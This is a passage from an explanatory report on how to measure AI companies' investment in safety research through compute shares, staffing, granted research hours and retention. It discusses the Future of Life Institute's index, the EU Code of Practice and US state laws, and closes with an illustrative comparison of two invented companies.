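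The capital share would be more informative if companies calculated it separately for each team. If capability researchers had $3 of compute for every dollar of pay and safety researchers had 50 cents, the reason might be that the safety team did more theoretical work, which needs little compute. But if both teams mostly ran experiments, the difference would suggest that managers had hired safety researchers without giving them enough compute to do their work.

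To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The company would report the average share of time spent on each activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing the output of AI agents. They warn that the figures could shift because company priorities changed rather than because AI had taken over more work, but a change in priorities is what someone judging commitment needs to know about. Waiting for chips would be worth adding to the proposed list of activities, although software would struggle to detect it because researchers usually do something else while they wait.

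The paper also recommends counting researchers by team and recording how performance varies among them, using measures such as salaries, completed goals or individual compute budgets. Compute budgets would be the most useful of these because they would show whether an experienced safety researcher can use as many chips as an equally experienced colleague who works on capabilities.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of these metrics record changes only after they have happened, that companies may classify the same activity differently, and that outsiders would find the numbers hard to check. Monitoring people's screens also raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues rate how a company distributes its compute as highly sensitive, so they suggest reporting it confidentially to governments, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. An industry total would protect each company's secrets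 but wouldn't show which companies are careful.

Voluntary disclosures by AI companies still leave gaps in the public evidence on safety resources. That evidence is no better than the evidence on automated AI research, which *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

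### What scorecards and laws ask for

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including their safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and published safety research. None of the indicators measures the share of compute, staff or spending that goes to safety. Seven experts grade the companies in the areas they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition with a C+.

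The institute also surveyed the companies, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. One question was about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, including approximately how many full-time equivalent technical staff they have. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named teams or areas of research but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team's stated work is immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, so the figure may not include any long-term safety research.

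Z.ai got a D- overall, while three companies that withheld their numbers got higher grades. Z.ai's grade may be fair, since it had no published safety framework and had commissioned no outside tests before release. But the difference shows that the grades measure something other than resources. Completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can get credit for replying even if it leaves out its headcount. The Future of Life Institute admits it often can't distinguish poor safety practices from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official company reports are true.

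The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, deals with resources more directly. Under it, companies agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and compute, and management has to oversee how these are allocated. However, the measure doesn't define "appropriate" as a percentage or an amount, and companies don't have to publish the figures, so a company that gives safety 2% of its R&D compute and one that gives it 20% could both claim to comply.

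The code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the Commission can enforce the rules for these models from 2 August 2026. The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. With so few companies, officials could realistically ask each one how many safety researchers it has and which of their compute requests it refused. CSET suggests that the chapter may indicate what regulators elsewhere will expect.

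American state laws focus on plans and incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including, as Chan and colleagues note, risks from using their models internally. It doesn't require them to disclose how much compute, money or staff they devote to this. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It is less clear whether Illinois's SB 315 would let the state demand such figures. A company could voluntarily include its safety share in the document California requires, as Dean and Larsen suggest.

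### Reading several figures together

A small set of figures is harder to manipulate than any single one, because relabelling work improves some of them and leaves the others unchanged. Consider two invented companies that each use 400 million chip-hours a year for R&D and report a safety share of 6%, or 24 million chip-hours:

| Figure for one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D compute | 6% | 6% |
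| Safety compute used for research, not operations | 18 million chip-hours | 6 million chip-hours |
| Safety research hours granted, out of hours requested | 18 of 22.5 million (80%) | 6 of 20 million (30%) |
| Capability research hours granted | 75% | 80% |
| Safety researchers, in FTEs | 60 | 60 |
| Senior safety researchers who stayed | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Outside testing before release | 30 working days | 5 working days |

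Company A's safety researchers have 300,000 chip-hours each, which together is enough for 53 runs that each use 1,000 chips for two weeks. Company B uses most of its safety compute for monitoring and standard tests, so its safety researchers have 100,000 chip-hours each, enough for 17 such runs in total.

Some of these differences could have innocent explanations. Company B may need more monitoring because it runs more AI agents than A. Its release may have been a small update that needed only a short test. If the company normally keeps 80% of its senior researchers each year, it would lose five of ten by chance in about 3% of years. The refused requests are the hardest to explain, because a shortage of chips can't fully account for managers granting 80% of the hours that capability researchers requested and only 30% of those that safety researchers did.

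Trends within one company are usually more reliable than comparisons between two, because a company can keep the same definitions from year to year. If B's safety share rose to 12% while its research hours, staff and proportion of requests granted stayed the same, the increase would probably come from relabelling or more monitoring. If B had shifted its priorities, its managers would be approving large safety experiments they used to refuse.
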